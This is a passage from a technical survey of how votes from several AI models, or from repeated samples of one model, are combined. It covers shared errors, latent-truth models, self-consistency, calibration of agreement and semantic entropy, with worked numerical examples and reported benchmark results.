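With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the values of a are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the pairwise products of the votes will average 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Someone who saw only these three averages could calculate a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, which gives an accuracy of 0.9 for the first voter. The same calculation with the indices exchanged gives the other two voters' accuracies, 0.8 and 0.7.

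These are averages over unlimited questions. With 100 questions, the standard error of the 0.24 is about 0.10. An error of that size could move the estimate of voter 1's accuracy down to 0.84 or up to an impossible value above 1.

The formula also leaves the sign of the a values undetermined, because a square root can be positive or negative. Voters with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have a values of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, which give the same products as accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A panel that is usually right and one that is usually wrong therefore fit the data equally well, however many votes are collected. Choosing between them requires an assumption. Ai and colleagues assume that every model does at least as well as random guessing, and Ahn's method requires every judge's scores to rise with quality. Such assumptions are reasonable for most questions but wrong for a set of questions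 on which most voters share the same misconception.

### How shared error passes for competence

Now suppose that voters 2 and 3 are built on the same underlying model. They are still right 80% and 70% of the time, but both are wrong on 15% of questions, compared with 6% if they were independent. They now agree on 80% of questions rather than 62%, and m₂₃ rises from 0.24 to 0.60. Voter 1's errors remain independent of theirs, so the other two products stay the same.

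The formula now gives voter 1 an a value of √(0.48 × 0.32/0.60) = 0.51, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.75. It gives voters 2 and 3 accuracies of about 0.97 and 0.82. The best voter now ranks last because the method assumes that voters agree only because they are both tracking the truth.

These ratings also make the vote less accurate. Voter 2 now outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote always follows voter 2 and is right 80% of the time. A plain majority would have been right 83% of the time, and voter 1 alone 90%.

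We cannot detect the mistake from the votes, because three independent voters with accuracies of about 0.75, 0.97 and 0.82 would produce every combination of votes exactly as often as these three do. When voters 1 and 2 disagree, we should follow voter 1 if errors are shared and voter 2 if they are not, but we could not determine whether errors are shared even from their votes on a million questions.

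The same thing happens with real models. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested 13 AI agents on 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic and professional subjects. Six agents used the same base model, Llama 3.2, with different prompts and tools, and were right only 43% to 49% of the time. Four others used Qwen2.5 and were right 76% to 83% of the time. Dawid and Skene's model was 50.0% accurate, compared with 62.4% for majority voting. Its answers matched the most common answer among the six Llama agents on 98.8% of questions, and its ranking of the agents' reliability had a correlation of −0.62 with their true accuracies. On simulated agents with independent errors, the same software was 99.2% accurate, compared with 97.8% for majority voting, so the failure came from the dependence between the real agents' errors and not from the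 software.

Repeated samples from one model cause a related error. The earlier model has accuracy 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the rest. If three of its samples are treated as three voters, each average product is (0.8² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.40, and the formula gives an accuracy of 0.82 instead of the true 0.60. Repeating the same wrong answer to a question raises the model's estimated accuracy.

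### Models of dependence

A fourth voter makes some shared errors visible. If all four are independent, the products must satisfy

m₁₂m₃₄ = m₁₃m₂₄ = m₁₄m₂₃,

since each side equals a₁a₂a₃a₄. If the fourth voter has accuracy 0.75, all of these equal 0.096 when errors are independent. When voters 2 and 3 share errors as before, the last one rises to 0.24, which reveals that some pair is not independent. But voters 1 and 4 could be the guilty pair, since there is a set of accuracies for which shared errors between those two would produce exactly the same votes. A fifth voter, independent of the others, would settle the matter if we could assume that only one pair shares errors.

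Jaffe and colleagues build a method on checks of this kind. They assume that each voter is a noisy copy of one of several hidden sources, and that the sources are independent of each other given the truth. Their algorithm scores every pair of voters by how badly the checks involving that pair fail, and uses the scores to group the voters. It then estimates each source's answers from its group and combines the sources as if they were the voters, so a hundred copies of one source add little more than a precise estimate of that source's answers.

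Tests of the method used three datasets from a competition in which many laboratories submitted programs to detect cancer mutations in DNA. Plain voting had error rates of 2.8%, 4.0% and 4.3%, with errors on the two classes weighted equally. A method that assumed the programs' errors were independent had rates of 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3%, and the method with hidden sources had rates of 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8%. Most of the improvement came from weighting programs by reliability, and allowing for dependence added less.

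Language models may not sort so neatly into groups. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, argue that AI judges have overlapping training data, architectures and prompts, which produce a dense web of correlations. They borrow the Ising model from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to point in the same direction. If each vote Jᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the probability of a set of votes, given the true answer, is proportional to

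exp(Σ hᵢJᵢ + Σ WᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hᵢ sets judge i's own tendency to say yes, and Wᵢⱼ sets how strongly judges i and j tend to say yes together.

If the W values are the same whatever the true answer, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the redundancy. If they depend on the true answer, the level of agreement is also evidence about that answer. In an extreme case that Balasubramanian and colleagues analyse, every judge says yes to half of the items in each class, so a single vote carries no information about an item's class. But the judges nearly all vote the same way on items of one class and split on items of the other. With a large panel, how lopsided the vote is can therefore separate the two classes almost perfectly, although the votes don't show which class is which.

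They compared the rules using six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and fitted every model without labels. The more flexible Ising model was right 90% of the time about whether a passage answered a question, 79% about whether a comment was toxic and 68% about whether a summary was accurate. A plain majority vote scored 80%, 69% and 60%, and a weighted vote that assumed independence scored 82%, 72% and 61%. Most of the gain over the majority vote therefore came from modelling dependence, unlike in the mutation data.

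This flexibility makes the model harder to estimate. With four judges, it has 21 unknown numbers, but the votes supply only 15 independent frequencies from which to estimate them. Six judges supply 63 frequencies for 43 unknowns, which is enough by this count, but the data must still fit the assumption that only pairs of judges interact. The method also assumes that the two voting patterns it finds are the true classes. If the judges behave very differently on long and short summaries, the patterns could reflect summary length instead.

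In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) address that danger by assuming that several hidden factors influence the judges' scores. One is the true quality of the response, and the others are distractions such as its length or style. Their algorithm first separates direct links between particular judges from factors that affect many judges at once, then splits those shared factors into components. In a dataset of scientific peer reviews, one component that the method classed as a distraction had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

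The scores alone don't show which component is quality. By default, one version of CARE assumes that quality is the strongest component. If length affects the judges' scores more than anything else does, this version will identify length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items as a safeguard when the assumption is in doubt, but that brings back some of the human supervision that agreement was supposed to replace.

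The CARE paper tested its method with 11 to 20 small open models as judges. On six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE's average error was 12.75% lower than plain majority's, and 26.8% lower on the best dataset. On six datasets with binary labels or preferences, the version meant for discrete labels beat majority every time, at best by 81.4% to 60.0%. The version that assumes the strongest factor is quality beat majority on only three of those six, and on one set of human preferences it scored 54.3% against majority's 62.6%. A developer without labels would have to choose between the two versions in advance.

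### Asking voters what others will say

We can also ask voters for more information instead of modelling their votes more carefully. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people for their own answer and a prediction of how others would answer, then chose whichever answer was more popular than predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes (the capital is Harrisburg). They expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who say no tend to know that the mistake is easy to make, and expect to be in the minority. The average prediction therefore overestimates the yes vote, which makes no the "surprisingly popular" answer.

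Weighting votes by confidence can't guarantee the correct answer, even when voters are perfectly rational, as Prelec and colleagues prove with two examples. In both, two-thirds of voters say yes and are 67% confident, while one-third say no and are 83% confident. The correct answer is no in the first example and yes in the second. The examples differ in what voters believed in advance and in how many people would say yes if yes were true. Any rule that uses only votes and confidences must give the same answer to both, so it gets one of them wrong.

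The voters' predictions distinguish the two examples. In the first, voters predict on average that 81% will say yes, so the actual 67% is surprisingly low. In the second, they predict 42%, so 67% is surprisingly high.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) have since extended the idea to rankings. In another experiment with human voters, they found that even a little prediction information helps. Related scoring rules, known as peer prediction, can also be used to evaluate models.

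The method works on a single question, with no record of past votes, because the predictions carry information that the votes lack. It needs voters who know roughly how the vote would split if each answer were true. It also needs some voters to hold the decisive evidence. If nobody had heard of Harrisburg, voters would not have expected the majority to disagree with them. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong.

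Ai and colleagues adapt the idea to language models by estimating each model's predictions from the votes instead of asking for them. Across many questions, they count how often model i gives one answer when model j gives another, and use these frequencies as model j's predictions about model i. With these estimates, the surprisingly popular rule does worse than majority voting. In a simulation with four independent voters of accuracy 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and two possible answers, it was right 79.9% of the time and majority voting 85.1%. The result does not show that asking models for their predictions would fail, because the method used only estimated ones.

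Ai and colleagues then reverse the rule. For each model, they use the prediction that would have gone with an answer it did not give. This inverse rule was right 90.5% of the time in the same simulation. On a question with two answers, both rules reduce to weighted votes. The surprisingly popular rule gives each model a weight of 1 minus its average product with the other models, and the inverse rule gives it 1 plus that average. The inverse rule therefore gives more weight to models that agree with the others, which is sensible if they agree because they are right. Ai and colleagues prove that, for conditionally independent voters, the inverse rule gives the correct answer a larger average lead than majority voting does. A larger average lead usually means more correct answers, but it does not guarantee them.

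With four strong models, the inverse rule raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.3% on a set of human preferences, from 89.3% to 90.0% on MMLU, and from 85.2% to 85.8% on predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health programme. A version that uses the rule's answers to estimate the models' accuracies and takes the optimal weighted vote did slightly better on the preference data and MMLU. The inverse rule beat majority voting in 46 of 48 combinations of models and datasets.

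### The same panel under different methods

Each of these methods beat plain majority in most of its inventors' own tests, but those tests used different voters and questions. Berti-Equille ran several of the methods on the panel of 13 agents, along with a new one, BP-TD. BP-TD weights each agent by one divided by the size of its group, so six agents built on Llama 3.2 together count as about one vote. It then estimates the answers and the agents' reliabilities much as Dawid and Skene's method does. Agents can be grouped by base model, as they are in the table, or by how often they give the same answer.

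| Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 62.4% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| Dawid and Skene's model | 50.0% | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| CARE (strongest factor taken as quality) | 58.0% | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| Inverse surprisingly popular rule | 63.9% | 52.6% | 85.3% |
| BP-TD | 71.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| Best single agent, chosen with labels | 82.3% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

TruthfulQA offers popular misconceptions as wrong options, and ARC consists of school science questions. Of the methods in the table that combine votes, only BP-TD on MMLU was significantly better than plain majority. Its lead shrank on a larger set of 10,000 MMLU questions but remained significant, at 70.7% to 67.4%. The inverse rule, which did well with four different models, was significantly worse than majority on TruthfulQA. It rewards agreement, and ten of the 13 agents here came from two base models. These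 modest results resemble Kohli's finding that better aggregation barely helped a nine-judge panel.

BP-TD's success on MMLU depends on the panel's largest group happening to be its least accurate. Berti-Equille tried hundreds of smaller random panels drawn from the same agents. BP-TD beat majority voting on MMLU in 98% of the panels where the largest group was not the most accurate, typically by ten percentage points. Where the largest group was the most accurate, BP-TD lost in 84% of panels, typically by three points. Discounting a group that agrees removes redundant errors, but it also discards votes that would have made the right answer win.

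Berti-Equille tested whether two statistics that need no labels could predict which panels BP-TD would help and which it would hurt. One of them was how often the largest group agrees with everyone else. Across all four benchmarks, neither statistic was appreciably better than a coin flip. Looking for agents that make the same mistakes fails when a group is large enough to dominate the vote. Without labels, the method must use its own estimates to decide what counts as a mistake, so the group's errors become the estimated truth and its members appear to make none.

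### Shared errors that votes cannot reveal

A method can detect that some voters share errors only by comparing them with voters that don't. If the whole panel shares an error, this comparison is impossible. Suppose that every model has learned from the same web pages and repeats what they say, apart from its own independent slips. The votes will then look exactly like those of independent voters, and a latent-truth model will fit them just as well. It will estimate how often each model matches the web pages, but the developer will mistake this for how often each model is correct.

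If all voters copy one hidden source, such as a common belief, their votes can be used to estimate how faithfully each voter copies it, but not how often it is right. A model that reproduces the common belief 90% of the time would get an estimated accuracy of 90%. Its true accuracy is 82% if the belief is right on 90% of questions and 58% if the belief is right on only 60%, yet the votes are the same in both cases. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge a form of this problem, noting that their model is not identifiable in general, meaning that different versions of it can predict the same votes.

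Even a perfect estimate of reliability would leave many answers unchanged. The four strong models that Ai and colleagues tested gave different answers on only 31% of MMLU questions. On the other 69%, every method that picks among the votes returns the models' shared answer, even if it is wrong.

More votes from the same kind of voter cannot resolve these ambiguities, but a small amount of outside information often can. Berti-Equille found that using only the agent that did best on 20 labelled questions was more accurate than every tested method of combining votes on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC.

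The three voters whose accuracies were impossible to determine show why so few labels can be enough. Voters 1 and 2 disagree on 26% of questions. Voter 1 is right in 69% of these disagreements if voters 2 and 3 share errors, but in only 7% if all three are independent. An expert who checked ten of the disagreements would, on average, find voter 1 right about seven times in the first case and less than once in the second.

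## Measurements on repeated samples from one model

When all the samples come from one model, there is no best voter that a developer could identify with a few labels, so the developer has only the vote counts. Experiments on questions with known answers show how much accuracy voting adds and how much to trust a large majority.

### Early and recent gains from voting

The 2022 paper that introduced self-consistency, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, compares the majority answer among 40 samples with a single response made by always taking the most probable token. Each prompt began with a few worked examples so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering. Voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, then one of Google's largest models, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice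 questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%.

In one arithmetic problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM's single response left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two of its samples reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. The idea behind self-consistency is that different lines of sound reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree.

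Majority voting helps more when the variety comes from sampling different reasoning than when it comes from reordering the prompt's worked examples. With LaMDA-137B, another Google model, a vote among 40 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 27.7%. A vote among the most probable responses to 40 different orderings of the worked examples raised it only to 19.2%. Five or ten samples were enough for most of the gain from sampling. Accuracy on GSM8K was also higher when more samples agreed, which suggested that developers could use low agreement as a sign that the model could not answer a question reliably.

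Voting still helps recent models that make many mistakes. Liao and colleagues used a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A vote among 16 samples raised its accuracy from 7.7% to 19.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school contest, and from 32.7% to 65.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier competition problems.

Majority voting adds less accuracy to models that are already accurate. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared one sample with a majority vote over eight. On MATH-500, four reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before answering, scored 94.8% to 96.4% with one sample and gained about 1.1 percentage points from voting. Four non-reasoning models scored 84.4% to 90.2% and gained 3.5 points. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors. On four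 other benchmarks, it removed about 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

Most published tests use small or older models. The largest model Althoubi tested has 32 billion parameters, several other studies use models with fewer than ten billion, and GPT-4.1, from 2025, is one of the few recent commercial models with published results of this kind. The strongest models of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes on these benchmarks, so the accuracy figures do not apply to them. It is unclear whether their remaining mistakes follow the same patterns.

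### Coverage and the plateau in majority accuracy

A majority vote misses a correct answer that appears in too few samples to win. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in *Large Language Monkeys* by drawing 10,000 samples per question. They defined coverage as the share of questions with at least one correct sample. On 128 problems from the MATH dataset, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried three methods of choosing among the samples: majority voting, taking the response that a reward model (a model trained to score responses) rated highest, and a vote weighted by those ratings. The accuracy of the best of these rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

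Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time. A hundred samples have a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer, and a thousand almost certainly include one, so coverage rises with the number of samples. The majority vote still goes to the model's most common answer in both cases.

 

As samples accumulate, the accuracy of voting approaches a limit. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that weighting the votes with a reward model raises this limit if the reward model scores correct responses above incorrect ones on average. The accuracy of Brown and colleagues' weighted vote still levelled off at around 100 samples.

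The rare correct answers often come from valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct responses to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was valid in 11 of the 15 responses they read. A good checker could therefore have recovered many correct answers that lost the majority vote. This argument is weaker for multiple-choice questions, where 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time.

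A more recent test on difficult science questions also shows majority accuracy rising very little with extra samples. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A single sample was right 34.2% of the time, a majority vote of 32 samples 36.2%, and a majority vote of 64 samples 36.9%.

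### When more samples lower accuracy

Majority accuracy can also rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found this in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* when they had GPT-3.5 assign one of four verdicts to each of 500 claims and increased the number of samples from 2 to 1,000. On one easy claim, the model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, so voting helped. On a hard one, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large vote was almost sure to be wrong.

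As the number of samples grows, average accuracy rises and then falls if accuracy improves quickly on the easy questions and drops slowly on the hard ones. Suppose 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy, with a single-sample accuracy of 0.85, and the rest are hard, with an accuracy of 0.4. One sample is right 67% of the time, a majority of five 71.1%, a majority of 11 69.7% and a majority of 101 about 61%.

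For a mix like this, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of samples, up to rounding:

K* = 2 · ln[α(2p₁ − 1)/((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂)/(p₁(1 − p₁))],

where α is the share of easy questions, p₁ is the accuracy on easy questions and p₂ is the accuracy on hard ones. In the example, K* is about 5.2, which agrees with the peak at five. To use the formula, a developer has to estimate α, p₁ and p₂ from questions with known answers.

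Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on many individual questions. Bahuguna found that a vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the GPQA questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, though both models' average accuracy rose. For Qwen, accuracy fell by 47 percentage points on the worst-affected question and rose by as much as 66 on a few others.

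Voting does less harm than these percentages suggest. If a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a large vote will almost never be right, but voting loses only the 20% chance that a single sample had. A developer who wants as many correct answers as possible should still vote here, because voting gains more on other questions than it loses on these. Questions where the most common answer was wrong were also unusually frequent, because both models were weak on this test. A single Llama sample was right only 27.3% of the time, when random guessing would score 25%.

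### How far to trust a large majority

Agreement is well calibrated if it matches accuracy. For example, the majority answer should be right on 70% of the questions where 70% of samples agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, counting responses with the same meaning as the same answer. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was unreliable in models further trained to follow instructions, and in base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

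The proposed explanation is based on how base models learn. Suppose that when 70% of a model's samples agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then predict its training text better by giving that answer slightly less probability. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this type is available, and they assume that ordinary training finds the improvements that are easy to learn. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach the majority answer. That is hard if the answer comes after a page of reasoning. Reinforcement learning also weakens the pressure towards calibration, since it rewards good responses rather than accurate probabilities. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration in the models developers usually use for voting,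 which have had this training and reason at length.

Temperature affects agreement too. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives 84% and 16%. This makes the majority look stronger without giving the model any more information about the answer.

On hard questions, even a large majority can be weak evidence. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. As Althoubi notes, the samples came from runs that students submitted separately for a course, without a record of the exact model version, so the figure is only a rough guide. In Bahuguna's experiment, on the questions where each model's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right 52.5%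 of the time for Qwen and 28.6% of the time for Llama. Llama did worse on those questions than on the ones with low agreement. The groups of questions were small, and Bahuguna does not settle the cause.

A preference for certain option letters may be part of the problem. If a model tends to choose "B" when it is unsure, its samples will agree for a reason unrelated to the question. When Ding changed the order of the options, majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. A developer can guard against this by shuffling the options between samples and counting votes by an option's content rather than its letter.

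Agreement can still save money by reducing the number of samples needed. Bahuguna drew eight samples first, accepted the majority answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and drew the full 64 otherwise. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of always drawing 64, while the method used only 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama. The rule avoided extra samples on questions where they would make little difference to the result, but it did not improve accuracy.

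Weighting votes by the model's own confidence does little to improve accuracy. In the 2022 experiments, weighting PaLM's votes by the length-adjusted probability of each response scored 74.1% on GSM8K, and a plain vote scored 74.4%. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting. Weighted and plain votes chose different answers in only 1.5% of cases, and the weighted answer was right in 56.3% of those.

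The final token of a response may carry so little information because the reasoning, sound or not, has already settled the answer. Bahuguna compared the probability of the option letter Qwen chose with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically more than 700 million times as probable. Among samples for the same question, correct ones were no more likely than incorrect ones to show a wide gap between the two probabilities.

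### Errors that repeat across samples

For voting, it matters whether a model's wrong answers coincide as well as how many there are. Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong samples drawn at random from the same question give the same answer:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1)/(n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. In the opening example, nine samples answered 84, four answered 42 and three gave other answers. If 84 is correct, the index is 12/42, or 0.29. If 42 is correct, it is 72/132, or 0.55.

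Qwen3 models can answer with or without extended reasoning using the same weights, so Althoubi could vary only the reasoning. The index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons.

| Benchmark | Answer format | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | Open | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
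| AMC | Open | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four options | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes got different questions wrong. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

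Reasoning can still help a developer who plans to vote. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half the samples were correct on 36.9% of questions without reasoning and on 13.6% with it. In the smaller set of such questions that remains with reasoning, though, the wrong samples are more likely to agree with each other. Both modes use the same trained weights, so the experiment measures the effect of reasoning at the time of answering, not the effect of reinforcement learning on the errors.

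In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted a model's most probable response as a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as it. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors on which the samples disagreed, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models grow, a larger share of their errors is unanimous.

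### What semantic entropy can catch

Semantic entropy is a way to detect likely errors from disagreement between samples. Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024. The method groups responses by meaning and then calculates

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of responses, or of their probability, in group c. The 16 votes in the opening example have an entropy of about 1.19. Sixteen responses with the same meaning have an entropy of zero. A high value is a warning that the model may be making up its answer.

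Tan and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance level. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and two datasets on errors where the samples disagreed, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

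The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed, and a measure of disagreement had almost nothing to detect. The measure can even score below 0.5, because samples sometimes disagree on questions the model gets right, which makes those answers look less certain than the unanimous errors. Farquhar and colleagues had acknowledged that such errors are a problem for the method.

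More surprisingly, methods that don't count votes also did worse on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. When they trained and tested it on the same dataset, it scored 0.86 to 0.96 on errors where samples disagreed, but 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. Adding the internal activity of a second model that had read the response raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. Both classifiers needed training on answers already marked right or wrong, so they reduce the need for human labels but don't remove it.

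### Mistakes that scatter and mistakes that coincide

Voting works best against arithmetic slips. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and the model has a 3% chance of a slip at each step. Only about 30% of samples will be free of slips, but if the slips lead to many different numbers, the correct answer will still win easily. This may explain why checking the arithmetic adds little to voting. Liao and colleagues had a second model rewrite each response's calculations as code, and gave extra votes to responses that passed the check. With 16 samples, this raised majority accuracy from 19.2% to 20.8% on AIME and from 65.0% to 65.5% on MATH-500. But the check was unreliable, so a better one might have helped more.

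A shared misconception leads many samples to the same wrong answer. Wrong answers are also more likely to match by chance on multiple-choice questions, which have few wrong options, but chance explains only part of the agreement. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine wrong options on MMLU-Pro, the collision index would be 0.11, but Althoubi measured 0.59 to 0.77. On AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, the index was only 0.10 to 0.26.

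Missing knowledge and ambiguous wording can both cause errors, but they affect agreement differently. To separate these causes, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. Each set had one question with a single correct answer, one with several correct answers, and one that lacked information needed to answer it. They tested five non-reasoning models, including GPT-4.1.

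Agreement was most informative on the questions with a single correct answer. When a model lacked the knowledge to answer, its responses tended to vary, so disagreement was a useful warning. Missing knowledge therefore does not necessarily produce a majority for a wrong answer, although it can if the model tends to repeat the same wrong guess.

When a question lacked necessary information, the models almost never asked for it. They tended to choose one interpretation and answer with apparent confidence. For example, someone who asks when "the war" ended might get the same date from every sample, but for the wrong war. Goloburda and colleagues found that measures of uncertainty were lower on these questions than on ordinary questions the models got wrong. More samples would not help, because the missing information has to come from the user.

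Questions with several correct answers cause the reverse problem. If a user asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, the samples might split evenly between Royalists and Parliamentarians. The split suggests uncertainty even though every sample is right. Goloburda and colleagues scored each measure on how well it identified the answers to reject, with 0 for random choice and 1 for a perfect ranking. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with a single correct answer, 0.429 on those with several, and 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and ambiguous questions.

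### Why the measurements need an answer key

All these studies identified false majorities by comparing the votes with known answers. Without an answer key, a developer can still calculate semantic entropy and count the different answers. But coverage, the collision index and the rate of self-consistent errors depend on knowing which samples are wrong.

The developer could measure accuracy at each level of agreement on questions with known answers, and assume that the same relationship holds for other questions. The results on GPQA Diamond show that this is risky when the questions with known answers are easier, because the same level of agreement can be much weaker evidence of a correct answer in graduate-level science than in school arithmetic. Questions with known answers may also be a poor guide to questions that no available expert can solve, since somebody was able to solve the former.

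Answer keys can be wrong too. While reading responses to GSM8K, Brown and colleagues found a problem whose listed answer was incorrect. It was the only GSM8K problem in their test on which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the listed answer in 10,000 samples. An experiment scored with that key would count the majority answer as wrong even if it was right.

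## Measurements of shared errors across different models

Software engineers tried voting to guard against mistakes long before language models existed. In "N-version programming", several people write the same program separately, and the system accepts the majority output. Some advocates also hoped to make testing easier by treating an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it, so that engineers wouldn't have to work out the right answer themselves. Both uses rely on separately written programs failing independently.

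*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another, heavily tested program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

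The students had worked separately, yet some made the same mistakes. For example, more than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, but checked for only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) at which they do. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of misdescribing it.

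### Three measures of shared error

One way to compare two models is to count how often they give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. If each question has four options, two models that guessed at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. This measure does not show how often both models are wrong on the same question.

Counting all agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree mostly by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy with the score

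κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they were independent and their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models agree on 90% of four-option questions. If each is right 90% of the time, the expected agreement is 81.3% and the score is 0.46. If each is right half the time, the expected agreement is 33.3% and the score is 0.85. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between the same two options count as similar even though their top answers differ.

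Kohli measures how many independent votes a panel is worth, with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. To apply it, we record each model's result on each question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and calculate the correlation between these records for every pair of models. If k voters have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose share of correct answers would vary as much as the panel's does. For Kohli's nine judges, the correlation between errors (φ) was 0.391 on the main dataset, so the effective number of votes was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Five judges with the same correlation would give 1.95. Adding more judges could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless their errors were less correlated.

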